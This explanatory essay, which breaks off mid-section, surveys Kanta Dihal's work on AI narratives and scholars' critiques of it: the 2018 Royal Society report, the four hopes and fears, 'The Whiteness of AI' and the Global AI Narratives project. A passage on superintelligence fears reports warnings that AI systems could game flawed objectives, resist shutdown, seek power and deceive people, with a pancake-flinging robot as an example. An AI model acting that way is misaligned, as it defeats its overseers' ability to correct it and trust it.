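# Kanta Dihal's influence on the study of AI narratives, and the responses of critics

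## How the study of AI stories became a research field

Kanta Dihal is a scholar of science communication who studies the stories people tell about intelligent machines. According to the Imperial College London staff profile *Dr Kanta Dihal*, Dihal worked at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence from 2017 to 2023 and is now an associate professor at Imperial. Dihal's 2018 Oxford doctorate was about how people communicate the conflicting interpretations of quantum physics to adults and children. Most of Dihal's later work on artificial intelligence (AI) was collaborative. The philosopher Stephen Cave, then the Leverhulme Centre's executive director, co-wrote a series of papers with Dihal, including "The Whiteness of AI" (2020), and the literary scholar Sarah Dillon edited their first book with them.

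The group used *AI narrative* broadly to mean a story, fictional or not, that features or is about intelligent machines. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), the main public report of the early work, covers novels, films, press coverage and science communication. The machine can be a robot, an automaton or even a cyborg, so long as someone has ascribed intelligence to it. The category includes both the golden servants in Homer's *Iliad* and an advertisement for Amazon's Alexa. This breadth makes it harder to generalize about the effects of these stories, because evidence that a newspaper headline changed a reader's mind doesn't show that a *Terminator* film did.

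A second term, *sociotechnical imaginary*, is older. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who work in science and technology studies, coined it for a shared vision of a desirable future that institutions back and that guides what technology gets built. Their first cases were the nuclear power programmes of the United States and South Korea. A film about a robot revolt is an AI narrative but not an imaginary, because no institution is trying to bring the revolt about. Cave, Dihal and Dillon later argued that the two belong together, and that stories are part of any imaginary.

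### What was new in 2017

Scholars had written about imagined machines for years. The historians Minsoo Kang and Elly Truitt had each published a history of automata, Truitt's covering the Middle Ages. The computer scientists Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz had traced three decades of AI coverage in the *New York Times*. The Cambridge group recruited both historians. Truitt spoke at its first workshop, and both Truitt and Kang wrote for its first book. The group treated Fast and Horvitz's work as a start that others should extend beyond one American newspaper.

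The group's main contribution was organisation. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, paid for the work of Cave, Dihal and Dillon through its grant to the Centre. "AI narratives" gave classicists, film scholars and roboticists a common name for what they were discussing. The group's partner was the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, which had just run a public dialogue on machine learning. The AI Narratives project grew out of questions that came up in that dialogue.

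The project held four workshops in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018, with more than 150 experts in all. Participants at the first discussed which stories about intelligent machines are most common and where they come from. For the second, the organisers invited scientists and others who had lived through the public arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and climate change. The third covered how stories shape the technology, and its speakers included the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan. The fourth brought in practitioners, including people from the BBC and *The Economist* and an official from the government department then responsible for digital policy.

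Dihal was a junior member of this group, a postdoctoral researcher who also coordinated the project. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists seven authors for the resulting report: Claire Craig (who was the Royal Society's chief science policy officer), Cave, Dihal, Dillon, Jess Montgomery, Beth Singler and Lindsay Taylor. The project's best-known vocabulary, a scheme that pairs four hopes for AI with four fears, was also a joint product. According to the programme in *AI Narratives Cambridge Interdisciplinary Performance Network Panel* (2018), Cave presented the "four dichotomies" at a Cambridge panel in February 2018, while Dihal spoke on personhood.

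### The 2018 report and its causal claim

The report, which the Royal Society published in December 2018, covers the English-speaking West, especially Britain. The team found that the common stories give intelligent machines human bodies and tend towards utopia or catastrophe, and that a narrow range of people both write them and appear in them. In 2017, the Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* had contrasted such stories with how AI was being used at the time, such as to help doctors detect breast cancer or emergency services respond faster to floods.

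Some of the report's explanations for this pattern are practical. People take humans as the model of intelligence and imagine machines doing human work, so they picture a robot servant looking like a human one. Film also needs physical characters, and the easiest way to make an audience care about a robot is to have an actor play it. Studios approve films that resemble earlier successes. Stories need conflict, which makes a pleasant future hard to write.

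The report's central claim is that these stories influence AI's "research, reception and regulation", that is, they affect AI through the people who build it, the public, and those who make the rules.

The team explained most fully how stories influence the public. Few people know much about how machine learning works, so they form expectations from the applications they have used and the stories around them. Stories that promise too much can create a bubble, and when it bursts, people lose confidence in the technology and in whoever promoted it. Frightening stories can lead people to debate humanoid robots instead of privacy or biased decisions, or to reject technology that would have helped them.

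Policymakers may respond to a story about AI because they believe it or because the public does. Too much hope can lead a government to leave alone a sector that needed rules or support, while too much fear can produce rules that stifle the sector or take up officials' time with a problem that did not need regulating.

The team had less evidence about developers. Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard had done qualitative research on what AI researchers read, from which the team concluded that science fiction has a significant but diffuse influence and may contribute to the field's lack of diversity. The team also suggested that stories affect funding, because hype draws research money towards whatever is prominent. It called for a large survey to find out whether science fiction affects researchers' choice of career and direction of work.

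The report states as fact that fictional and non-fictional stories have effects in the real world, yet it also calls for more research to build the evidence for that role. The team described the text as a write-up of workshop discussions, not a systematic review. Its most detailed evidence is three case studies from the second workshop. In the nuclear case, the American official Lewis Strauss promised in 1954 that atomic power would produce energy "too cheap to meter", and people were still citing the promise as an example of hype decades later. In the case of genetically modified crops, the dispute took in older grievances about corporate control and colonialism.

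These analogies are useful, but they rest on participants' recollections and concern non-fiction: speeches, campaigns and press coverage. Most of the report's examples about AI are films and novels. Overselling a power station is different from filming a murderous android, so the first case does not establish much about the second. The nuclear case also complicates the worry about fear, because some participants thought public dread had helped by pushing nuclear developers to build safety into their working culture.

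The recommendations are modest. The team wrote that controlling public narratives is "neither achievable nor desirable" and instead proposed six directions for research. The first, a comparison across cultures, became the Global AI Narratives project under Dihal's leadership. The team also offered journalists, artists and scientists questions to think about, such as which images might replace the humanoid robot. The Royal Society's press notice, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), was blunter, stating that "we" must diversify AI's image in popular culture to secure public confidence. This aim differs somewhat from keeping the public well informed, since an informed public might reasonably have less confidence.

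### The 2020 book

Cave, Dihal and Dillon edited *AI Narratives: A History of Imaginative Thinking about Intelligent Machines*, which Oxford University Press published in 2020. The first half of its sixteen chapters is chronological, starting with Homer, and the second covers modern themes, including slavery, cyberpunk, sex robots and mind uploading. In the closing chapter, Gabriel Recchia uses computational methods to analyse screen stories and finds the word "control" throughout them. Recchia adds that real AI systems fail in ways films seldom show, such as flinging a pancake as high as possible when told to keep it off the floor.

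The editors stated their causal claim more cautiously here than the project had in 2018. They wrote that stories matter because they form the "backdrop" against which people develop and judge AI systems, a word that does not necessarily imply that stories cause anything. The wording suits a collection of literary and historical essays, which can show what stories contain and how they changed but cannot measure what readers did afterwards.

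Henrickson (2020) reviewed the book in December of that year, welcoming it as an opening for "AI humanities" and recommending individual chapters for teaching. Henrickson also criticized the separately written chapters for returning to the same examples, such as *Blade Runner*, and rarely referring to one another. According to the review, none of them deals adequately with the possibility that a machine might have an intellect independent of human purposes. As a result, Henrickson argued, the book largely restates the widely accepted view that imagined machines are slaves, superhuman, or both, and is less imaginative than its subject would suggest.

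Henrickson also wanted more on non-fiction, and Cave's chapter on mind uploading offers a reason to include it. Cave argues that speculative non-fiction had helped the idea win public support, while novels and films had treated it with more nuance. If Cave is right, fiction was the corrective in this case, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which science fiction misleads the public and sober communication corrects the error.

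### Who took the work up

Influence can mean that a scholar cites the Cambridge work in a footnote, that a scholar applies its framework to new material, or that a picture editor or an official decides something differently because of it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

The clearest case of researchers reusing this work is a set of interviews from the summer of 2020. The interviewers started from Cave, Dihal and Dillon's book and Jasanoff's concept of imaginaries, and asked 25 scholars of AI and its possible futures which stories dominate and which are missing. The interviewees complained that the stories were polarised, presenting AI either as a threat or as a simple fix for problems that are really political. One suggested testing any story about AI by replacing "AI" with "software" and seeing whether it still makes sense. The interviewees said that accounts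 of everyday life with the technology, and of what people might want from it, were missing. Several blamed large technology companies as much as Hollywood.

This shows that the framework was used, but it does not confirm the framework's claims. The questions presupposed that dominant narratives exist, and the interviewees had a professional interest in the answer. The interviews record what specialists believed the public was hearing.

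The phrase "AI narratives" has also moved away from fiction. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, examines about a dozen common claims about AI, such as that it is neutral, makes decisions, or will save the environment. Rehak holds that narratives affect how people design, use and regulate AI, which is close to the three routes of 2018. But Rehak excludes "primarily fictional" narratives, apparently because the paper is mainly concerned with what people now say about products like ChatGPT. Rehak names critics of computing such as Joseph Weizenbaum and Hubert Dreyfus as predecessors.

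The most direct practical application of this research is to pictures. The Royal Society report had objected to stock images of AI as a white plastic man with Caucasian features. Better Images of AI, a collaboration that the British non-profit We and AI coordinates, offers free alternatives. Dihal's contribution is clear in this case, because she and Tania Duarte of We and AI wrote the collaboration's 2023 guide for people who create images or choose them professionally. There is no way to tell from the guide whether newsrooms choose different images as a result.

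Other organisations have run similar events. Cheltenham Festivals helped to produce a report on AI narratives after a 2023 summit that included academics, artists, government and the intelligence services. Levent's *Stories for the Future* describes a workshop at which technical and creative experts tried to imagine new stories about AI. People could easily think of holding such an event without having heard of the Cambridge project, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

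Claims of influence on policy need the most care. Even the obvious candidate, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's report *AI in the UK*, cannot have relied on the Royal Society report, because it was published eight months earlier, in April 2018. Its second chapter does open with a complaint that could have come from a Cambridge workshop, that AI in popular culture is "light-years away" from the mundane reality.

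The Lords committee could have relied on the people behind the project. Three of the four workshops had taken place by 6 September 2017, the committee's deadline for written evidence. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Lords AI committee written evidence* records that the Leverhulme Centre submitted evidence written mainly by Cave. However, the committee does not cite that submission in its passage on public narratives. It cites the Royal Society on public attitudes to machine learning, a term that only 9% of people in one survey had heard. For the view that Hollywood and the press had made the public unduly negative about AI, it cites four witnesses: the computer scientist Toby Walsh, the online grocer Ocado, the Foundation for Responsible Robotics and Will Slocombe, a literary scholar who had spoken at the project's first workshop. It is unclear from the footnotes whether Slocombe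 took the argument from the workshop to the Lords or already held it.

The Lords committee concluded that government should not intervene in how the media report on AI, nor try to promote an entirely positive view of it. The Royal Society later took a similar line about not controlling narratives, but its report cites the Lords report, not the other way round. Both drew on a worry already common in British science policy, that the public might turn against AI as it had against GM crops. Several witnesses with no visible connection to Cambridge raised this worry with the committee.

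The Lords did praise the Leverhulme Centre elsewhere in their report, as an excellent example of collaboration between AI specialists and other disciplines. Dihal quoted the compliment in a 2018 talk at an event held by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. In her slides, *Global AI Narratives*, which are on the ITU's website, she sought academic partners for a planned series of workshops in Asia, Africa and South America, and promised a report to a UN summit on AI the following year. The slides do not describe the talk as advice to the UN.

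Cave, not Dihal, also gave evidence on technological risk to the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning. This shows that the Centre's director had access to policymakers, but not that the research on stories changed a decision. Evidence of that would be a recommendation or rule that officials traced back to the research, and none of these parliamentary and UN documents contains one. The survival of the general idea is also little evidence of such an effect. Lynch (2024), in *Hollywood has 'helped to fan flames of fear about AI', peers hear*, reported that peers were told in March 2024 that films such as *The Terminator* had fed public fear of AI, but witnesses had been telling the Lords this since 2017.

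## Readings of films and books, and the objections to them

Cave and Dihal set out the four pairs of hopes and fears in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the contents by what people want from intelligent machines and what they dread:

- Immortality and inhumanity: people hope AI will let them live much longer, and fear losing their identity in the process. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has written hopefully about living forever. The computer scientist Bill Joy, in a 2000 essay for *Wired*, doubted that a person downloaded into a machine would still be human.
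- Ease and obsolescence: people hope for a life free of work, and fear becoming useless. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", robots take over every task and leave people with nothing to do.
- Gratification and alienation: people hope AI will fulfil their desires, and fear that they will then stop needing one another. In the film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his operating system.
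- Dominance and uprising: people hope AI will give them power over others, and fear that it will turn on them. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military defence computer tries to exterminate humanity.

Cave and Dihal called these "some of the fundamental hopes and fears" rather than a complete list, and the categories do not measure how common each one is. They have been easy to reuse, though. For the survey *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal turned them into eight claims for members of the public to judge.

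In Cave and Dihal's account, control links each hope about AI to its corresponding fear. Dihal argued in a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education that a machine needs humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, and that those same qualities would give it the autonomy to choose not to.

This explains an uprising well, but it fits some of the other pairs less well. Williamson's robots forbid anything risky because they strictly follow their instruction to protect people, not because they rebel. A man can also drift away from his friends while his software does exactly what he wants. "Control" therefore covers several kinds of loss, only some of which require a machine with a will of its own.

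### Robot revolts as slave revolts

Dihal looked more closely at uprisings in *Enslaved Minds*, a chapter of the 2020 book. Dihal argues that throughout history, people who lived in ease did so by handing their work to an exploited underclass. Machines seem to offer a way to live in ease without exploiting anyone. But giving a machine a mind raises a great moral problem that giving it muscle power does not, because if human slaves were right to rebel, intelligent machines might be too.

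Dihal's three cases all concern artificial workers. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", a company manufactures workers because they are the cheapest labour available, and the workers eventually kill almost everyone. The "replicants" of *Blade Runner* (1982) are bioengineered labourers who come back to Earth to demand longer lives. In Jo Walton's Thessaly novels, the goddess Athena founds Plato's ideal city and has robots do the work, until Socrates discovers that they can think.

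On this reading, dominance can turn into uprising without any malfunction. An owner wants a servant that can understand an order and use judgment in carrying it out, but such a servant can also understand its own position. Henrickson quotes Dihal's conclusion that the uprising story is "not about the technology itself" but reflects older accounts of people used as tools. Genevieve Liveley and Sam Thomas, who also contributed to the book, trace the idea back to Homer, whose intelligent machines they describe as artificial slaves that rank above an oar and below a human.

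The interpretation is persuasive for these works, but Dihal chose works that suit it. The computer in *The Terminator*, a weapon that attacks its makers, is harder to see as an exploited labourer with a just grievance.

### Fiction as forecast or metaphor

Hermann's *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020) and the longer *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021) warned against taking such stories as forecasts. Hermann argues that storytellers usually begin with a human drama and invent whatever AI it requires. In *Ex Machina* (2014), for example, a technology executive invites a young programmer, Caleb, to test an android called Ava. Viewers have to know that Ava is a robot and then, like Caleb, stop thinking about it. This is why an actress plays Ava, and we can learn nothing from that choice about how engineers would build such a machine.

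Hermann also thinks fictional AI is often a metaphor. In Hermann's reading, HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, can stand for organisations that blame "human error" because they cannot admit their own flaws, and *Ex Machina* is about sexism. Like the 2018 report's team, Hermann worries that talk of robots crowds out discussion of present problems, such as software that governments and companies use to score, monitor and manipulate people. Hermann thinks debates about robot rights, for example, can distract from the people in poorer countries who label data and moderate violent content.

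Hermann disagrees most directly with Cave and Dihal over their statement in the 2019 paper that stories about intelligent machines "should broadly reflect the actual state and possibilities of the technology". Hermann accepts this standard for science communication but not for fiction, which would lose much of its meaning if writers had to be accurate. One of Hermann's examples is *Ghost in the Machine* (2019), a documentary about machine consciousness that the Leverhulme Centre helped make, in which a child actor plays an AI trying to get out of a research facility. The example is awkward for the Cambridge group because a documentary should have been accurate by Hermann's standard, and arguably by Cave and Dihal's too.

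Hermann is right that accuracy is a poor standard for novels, but this objection does not apply to all of Cave and Dihal's work. In her chapter on revolt, Dihal reads robots metaphorically, as a way to think about slavery, much as Hermann interprets the replicants in *Blade Runner*.

Hermann's worry also matters most if Cave and Dihal are right about the influence of stories. Hermann acknowledges this, writing that literal readings can mislead "if it is the case" that stories affect research, public opinion and regulation. If they don't, someone who mistakes HAL for a prediction has misread a film, with little effect beyond that. Hermann cites a 2019 survey in which Germans named the Terminator and R2-D2 among the best-known fictional AIs, but many people can name R2-D2 without expecting such robots to exist.

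Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, objects to the four pairs themselves. Heffernan argues that such general categories necessarily lose the stories' cultural and historical detail, and that Cave and Dihal ignore the differences between fiction and non-fiction by combining the two.

The first point is true of any scheme that reduces 300 works to four headings, but for *R.U.R.* the lost detail was important. Heffernan reads the play as an attack on the logic of automation and profit, which the label "uprising" does not convey. Dihal's chapter restores some of this history, though it emphasises slavery more than factory production.

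The second point is more damaging. Kurzweil wants readers to believe his forecasts, whereas the makers of *The Terminator* only needed viewers to accept the story during the film. A combined survey works well for showing that both express the same hopes and fears, but researchers have to separate forecasts from fiction before claiming anything about influence, as Cave did in the chapter on mind uploading.

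Cave and Dihal do not appear to have published a reply to Hermann or Heffernan. *Publications*, a list on Dihal's website, includes no title that indicates one, although they may have responded in passing elsewhere. The list does include a 2024 chapter called "Good Technology Needs Good Stories", a title that does not suggest a change of position.

### Does fear of superintelligence come from fiction?

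Heffernan argues more broadly that the fear of superintelligent machines comes from fiction, not science. Heffernan first cites the mathematician Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). In Butler's satire, people are so afraid of evolving machines that they destroy 271 years of inventions, after arguing for years about whether to spare a laundry mangle. Butler later explained that the argument about machines was an example of misused analogy. Turing's colleague Irving John Good, who wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s, also said that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

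Both men knew the fiction and cited it, but this doesn't show that they had no other grounds. In the same passage, Turing gave reasons that do not depend on Butler, though they may be bad ones. He reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other.

An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs, a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and atomic bombs turned out to work. An origin in fiction is a reason for suspicion only if people have nothing else to support the idea. Heffernan does claim that fiction often stands in for proof in AI, but showing this requires examining the arguments people now give.

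The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that Heffernan criticises, gives some of those arguments on its website. It warns that AI systems could optimise flawed objectives, drift from their original goals, seek power, resist shutdown and deceive people. These are claims about how real systems behave, and researchers can test them without relying on fiction. The pancake-flinging robot in Recchia's chapter is a small, harmless example of a system optimising a flawed objective. None of this proves that AI could cause human extinction, but anyone who rejects the warning has to address the evidence for it, regardless of where Turing got the idea.

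Heffernan has a better argument against Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Hinton pointed out that there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Heffernan answers that Hinton treats violence and manipulation as signs of intelligence and projects them onto machines. Cave (2020) had similarly argued that equating intelligence with dominance encourages fears of superintelligence. This is a reasonable objection to Hinton's analogy, but it does not address the worry about flawed objectives, because a machine can pursue a badly chosen goal without any wish to dominate.

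Heffernan also believes in the power of stories at least as firmly as Cave and Dihal do. In Heffernan's account, Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, and HAL has inspired AI researchers ever since. Kubrick's interviews support the claim about the advisers, but HAL's influence on researchers is harder to document. Heffernan says too that talk of extreme risk distracts people from present harms, a claim that needs to be tested by experiment.

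### "The Whiteness of AI"

The most widely noticed of these readings is Cave and Dihal's *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), which more than 100 media outlets covered, according to Dihal's publication list. Cave and Dihal argue that people in the Anglophone West mostly portray intelligent machines as white in colour, White in ethnicity, or both. They use the sociologist Joe Feagin's idea of a "white racial frame", a set of stereotypes, images and stories that keeps a racial hierarchy in place.

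They first needed to show that people see machines as having a race. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues had recoloured photographs of a humanoid robot to match different human skin tones. Across the experiments, 53% to 70% of participants assigned the robot the matching race, and only 7% to 20% chose "does not apply". In a video game that required quick decisions about whom to shoot, players showed similar bias against Black-coloured robots and Black people.

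Cave and Dihal then looked at four categories of machine:

- Humanoid robots, such as Hanson Robotics' Sophia, which has a White woman's face.
- Chatbots and virtual assistants, which tend to use standard White middle-class English. A former Apple employee recalled asking why the team developing Siri was not working on African American English, and hearing from his boss that Apple's products were "for the premium market".
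- Stock images, for which Cave and Dihal ran two Google searches in April 2020.
- Films and television, where White actors play the Terminator, the replicants and Ava, and voice HAL.

The evidence is uneven. Two searches on one day make a small sample, and the films are listed as examples rather than counted. One source that Cave and Dihal quote says that most lifelike robots have "Asian or Caucasian" features, which is not quite the same as White.

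Cave and Dihal offer three interpretations of the pattern. The simplest is that White designers and film-makers make AI White like themselves without noticing. Cave and Dihal think this is only part of the answer, because White creators have not made all their imaginary beings White. For example, Ming the Merciless, the alien emperor in *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian stereotype.

Cave and Dihal's second interpretation is that people imagine AI as intelligent, professional and powerful, and that within the white racial frame, those qualities belong only to White people. This would explain why the rebels in *Blade Runner* are White, although Dihal reads the story as modelled on slave revolts. They argue that White audiences can imagine being overtaken only by superior versions of themselves.

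The third is that White robot servants make possible a White utopia with no people of colour, even as servants. This is the most speculative of the three and the hardest to test. If designers made robot servants Black instead, a critic could reasonably object that this revived racist ideas about servitude, so either choice would seem to confirm the influence of racism.

Hermann prefers to explain the casting by the film industry's exclusion of people of colour, and thinks it reveals little about technology. Hermann points to newer series such as *Westworld* and *Humans*, which have more diverse android casts, as a sign that the industry is changing. Cave and Dihal mention the same two series as recent exceptions.

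### Replies from other scholars

Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, broadly agreed with Cave and Dihal but thought they had neglected gender, since many of the machines that White men supposedly build in their own image resemble daughters, wives and secretaries. The creator of the robot Sophia, for example, said he had modelled its features partly on Audrey Hepburn and his wife. Yet 14 of the 18 robots in one of Cave and Dihal's image searches looked male, and several posed like Rodin's *Thinker*. Park concluded that writers imagine AI as a man reasoning alone, while companies sell it as a woman who serves attentively.

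Park also argued that fiction portrays White machines in many ways, not all of which suggest intelligence. The robot boy in Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* is innocent and vulnerable, and the outdated android Odi in *Humans* loses its memory. In Park's view, more diverse casting would not solve the problem either. Darth Vader is voiced by a Black actor, and Park thinks this reinforces the story's racial framing by giving a Black voice to the dark side.

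A literary and film scholar, writing in the same journal in 2022, objected more narrowly that Cave and Dihal had illustrated their argument with a still of Ava, though *Ex Machina* has a mixed cast. It includes three White androids and three who are clearly not White, and Ava escapes wearing skin taken from an Asian-looking android. A Hispanic actor plays Nathan, the genius who built them, and the pale Caleb ends the film locked in and looking foolish.

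Cave and Dihal had already given a fuller reading of *Ex Machina* in *Race and AI* (2021), their reply to Park. They argued that portrayals can be varied without being diverse. White machines can be heroes, villains or children, while machines of other races get a few stereotyped parts. In the film, Ava is eloquent and passes as human. Kyoko, who looks Japanese, is a silent servant, and the Black android Jasmine has no head.

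This is a good answer to anyone who only counts the cast. But Cave and Dihal leave out an android, played by a Mongolian actress, who is neither silent nor servile. In her brief time on screen, she demands her freedom and smashes her arms to pieces against the glass of her cell.

In their reply to Park, Cave and Dihal also describe a dilemma for designers, which they take from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. A White robot reinforces the link between Whiteness and intelligence, but a robot servant of any other race recalls a history of racial servitude. They discuss three possible solutions. Designers could make machines that do not look or sound human, but people often trust humanlike machines more. In one study, users felt closer to a chatbot that shared their racial identity, and the effect was especially strong among Black participants. Storytellers could criticise the stereotype openly,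 as *Westworld* does when Maeve, a Black android who runs a brothel, leads a revolt. They could also give powerful roles to people of colour, as when Anthony Mackie plays an android soldier in *Outside the Wire* (2021).

The last two options suit film-makers better than engineers, because a company that sells a voice assistant is selling a servant and cannot easily script it to rebel.

*The White of the AI*, an essay in Quillette, rejects the whole approach. It objects that Cave and Dihal relied on just 39 images and left out counterexamples such as Kyoko and Hiroshi Ishiguro's lifelike Japanese robots, and says that white plastic suggests race no more than a white fridge does. The complaint about sample size is fair, but the essay overlooks the experiments in which most people did see a race in a robot's colour.

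Counting more films could answer that complaint by showing whether powerful androids are mostly White, but it would not resolve every disagreement about meaning. Park sees Arnold Schwarzenegger's muscular Terminator as a "dark" savage, while Cave and Dihal think his muscles represent the White ideal of mind over body, and both readings fit the film.

Cave and Dihal also suggest that White robots could discourage people of colour from careers in AI, lead people to trust a machine over a person of colour, and focus public concern on the jobs of White professionals. They worded these claims cautiously, with "could" and "we might speculate". The claims concern effects on people, which even a complete list of films could not establish. Cave and Dihal's best evidence about people comes from experiments on the colour of robots.

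## Comparisons across cultures and the charge of Western bias

Cave and Dihal limited their argument about Whiteness to the Anglophone West, and most of the Cambridge group's early work has the same limit. The work is therefore open to a charge of Western bias.

One version of the charge is that the early studies covered too little of the world. The Leverhulme Centre acknowledges this on its page *AI Narratives and Justice*, which describes the first project as a study of stories "in the Anglophone West" and the Global AI Narratives project as an extension of it to other regions.

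The other version of the charge is that the group, or people who use its work, treated findings about English-language stories as findings about everyone. This is more serious, because a narrow sample does little harm if people remember that it is narrow. Heffernan's objection that the four pairs of hopes and fears lose cultural detail is close to this charge.

The group's own descriptions of its work give this version some support. The 2018 report covered only the English-speaking West, but an early project statement, *Global AI Narratives (CFI, University of Cambridge)*, refers to stories "prevalent in North America and Europe", which includes countries where English is not the main language, such as France and Poland. Dihal, Hollanek and colleagues (2021) went further in *Imagining a Future with Intelligent Machines*, a report on the Middle East and North Africa. They wrote that *The Terminator*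 and *I, Robot* had shaped people's ideas of AI, and that these ideas had in turn shaped how people implement the technology "across the globe". Dihal said in the Research Comms Podcast's *Interview with AI expert, Dr Kanta Dihal* that both films had come up in a survey of the British public. Such a survey can show which films Britons think influenced them, but not how governments or companies elsewhere use AI.

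### The Terminator and Doraemon

One of the group's favourite comparisons shows how a reasonable observation can become a stereotype. In its December 2018 press notice, the Royal Society asked why Western stories mostly show aggressive machines like the Terminator, while Japanese fiction "more frequently" presents them as friends or tools, like the cartoon robot cat Doraemon. This claim is about frequency, so someone could check it by counting.

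On the Research Comms Podcast, Dihal drew the contrast more sharply. She called Doraemon Japan's "great mascot of artificial intelligence" and described Astro Boy, an older cartoon robot, as "very much the opposite of the Terminator". She said that these stories affect how people respond to technology, and that a history of fictional robot friends helps the Japanese accept care robots. But she also mentioned that Japan has an ageing population to look after, whereas India worries more about unemployment. An ageing country might welcome care robots even without such stories.

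In the 2021 report, Dihal and colleagues also offered a philosophical explanation, attributing Japan's friendly machines to a tradition that emphasises the connections between humans, animals and machines. This explanation is much harder to test than a count of films, and it makes exceptions on both sides easy to overlook. R2-D2 and WALL-E are as friendly as Doraemon, and the Japanese film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) features a program that escapes from the officials who made it.

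In *Global AI cultures*, Natale, Biggio, Arora and colleagues (2025) object to this picture of Japan. They argue that people often stereotype the country by stressing emotional bonds between humans and robots, when such bonds are part of how people everywhere deal with social AI.

Šabanović (2014) studied Japanese robotics researchers through interviews, observation and published documents, with the robot seal PARO as one case, and found that they invoke Japanese culture to justify their work and help it win social acceptance. If so, roboticists themselves partly promote Japan's tradition of friendly-robot stories, and the tradition is unlikely to be an independent cause of their success.

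### The Global AI Narratives project

Dihal led the Global AI Narratives project, the group's main attempt to widen its view. It held a workshop in Tokyo in September 2018 in partnership with Waseda University. The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave $229,960 for work from December 2018 to July 2021, and the project ran until 2022. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the other funders were the Leverhulme Trust and DeepMind Ethics & Society, part of the Google-owned AI company DeepMind.

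DeepMind's funding is relevant because a company that builds AI benefits when the public trusts it, and the Royal Society had named public confidence as a goal in 2018. There is no sign that the company influenced the findings. The project's final book includes a chapter called "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa", which a company seeking good publicity would be unlikely to commission.

The project's members wanted to find out how different cultures see the risks and benefits of AI, and to promote stories from underrepresented regions. These aims can conflict. A researcher who wants to promote alternatives has a reason to look for differences between cultures, and may be less interested in evidence of similarity, such as people in Cairo and Chicago watching the same films.

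The main method was again the workshop. The Leverhulme Centre planned ten, each in a different region outside the UK and North America, and by 2021 the team described a series of eleven. The organisers invited scholars of science fiction, artists, AI researchers, philosophers and anthropologists. In October 2019 they held a workshop with a research centre at the American University in Cairo, where participants spoke in English or Arabic. Workshops like this are good for finding works outsiders don't know, but they don't systematically sample a region's stories, let alone its public.

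### What is in *Imagining AI*

The project ended in a book, *Imagining AI* (2023), which Cave and Dihal edited for Oxford University Press. They had planned it from the start. In 2018 slides on the ITU's website, Dihal announced a Global AI Narratives book for 2021, and the Templeton grant record lists an academic collection among the expected results. The book, which fills a gap the group itself had pointed out, therefore cannot have begun as a reply to Hermann, Park or Heffernan, who published their criticisms between 2020 and 2023.

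Two introductory chapters come before four regional parts:

- Europe has six chapters, on France, Italy, Germany, Poland, the Soviet Union and Russia.
- The Americas and Pacific also have six, covering the United States, Brazil, Latin American art, Chilean science fiction and two Indigenous perspectives.
- Africa, the Middle East and South Asia have four. One is on the Indian writer Satyajit Ray, and another is Rachel Adams's chapter on the *ogbanje*, a spirit child in Igbo tradition.
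- East and Southeast Asia have seven, including four on China.

The coverage is uneven. Europe has more chapters than Africa, the Middle East and South Asia together, and the only chapter on Southeast Asia is about Singapore. Cave and Dihal co-wrote four of the 25 chapters, including those on the United States and on the Middle East and North Africa.

The European chapters are still useful because they show that "the West" is not one culture either. Ho and Hoang (2024), in *Toward a pluralism of perspectives on AI*, single out Eleonora Lima's chapter on *Ranxerox*, an Italian comic about an android of the same name. In Lima's reading, the android's mixture of materials represents the equally mixed Italian protest movement of 1977, which rejected traditional middle-class values. The rebellious machine here stands for human rebels, whereas in Cave and Dihal's scheme it is something to fear.

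The second chapter compares how speakers of Germanic, Romance and Slavonic languages, Chinese and Japanese refer to intelligent machines. Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White, who wrote the Japanese part, explain in a related article, *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* (2022), that the Japanese words *chinō* (intelligence) and *kokoro* (mind) both evoke the heart as well as the brain. So when writing on AI reached Japan in the 1960s, representing intelligence in a machine already involved representing emotion. Because researchers understood emotion as something a body does, they tended to think that intelligence needed a body too. White and Katsuno think this is why AI and humanoid robots have often developed together in Japan.

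The connotations of "artificial" also change in translation. According to Urbanomic's *Translating Chinese AI*, the Chinese term *rengong zhineng* came from the Japanese *jinkō chinō*, and both mean something like "humanmade intelligence", without the English suggestion of something fake or alien.

Such comparisons are suggestive, but a word's parts are weak evidence of what people think when they use it. Few English speakers picture a clerk doing sums when they hear "computer". "Artificial" can also mean made by people. The English term "artificial intelligence" was also one group's choice. The computer scientist John McCarthy and colleagues used it in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop, and not everyone who attended liked it.

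### Japan without the stereotype

Katsuno and White also wrote the book's chapter on Japan, "Engineering Robots With Heart in Japan", whose subtitle refers to the "politics of cultural difference". Their 2022 article illustrates these politics by comparing two ways of building machines that deal with emotion.

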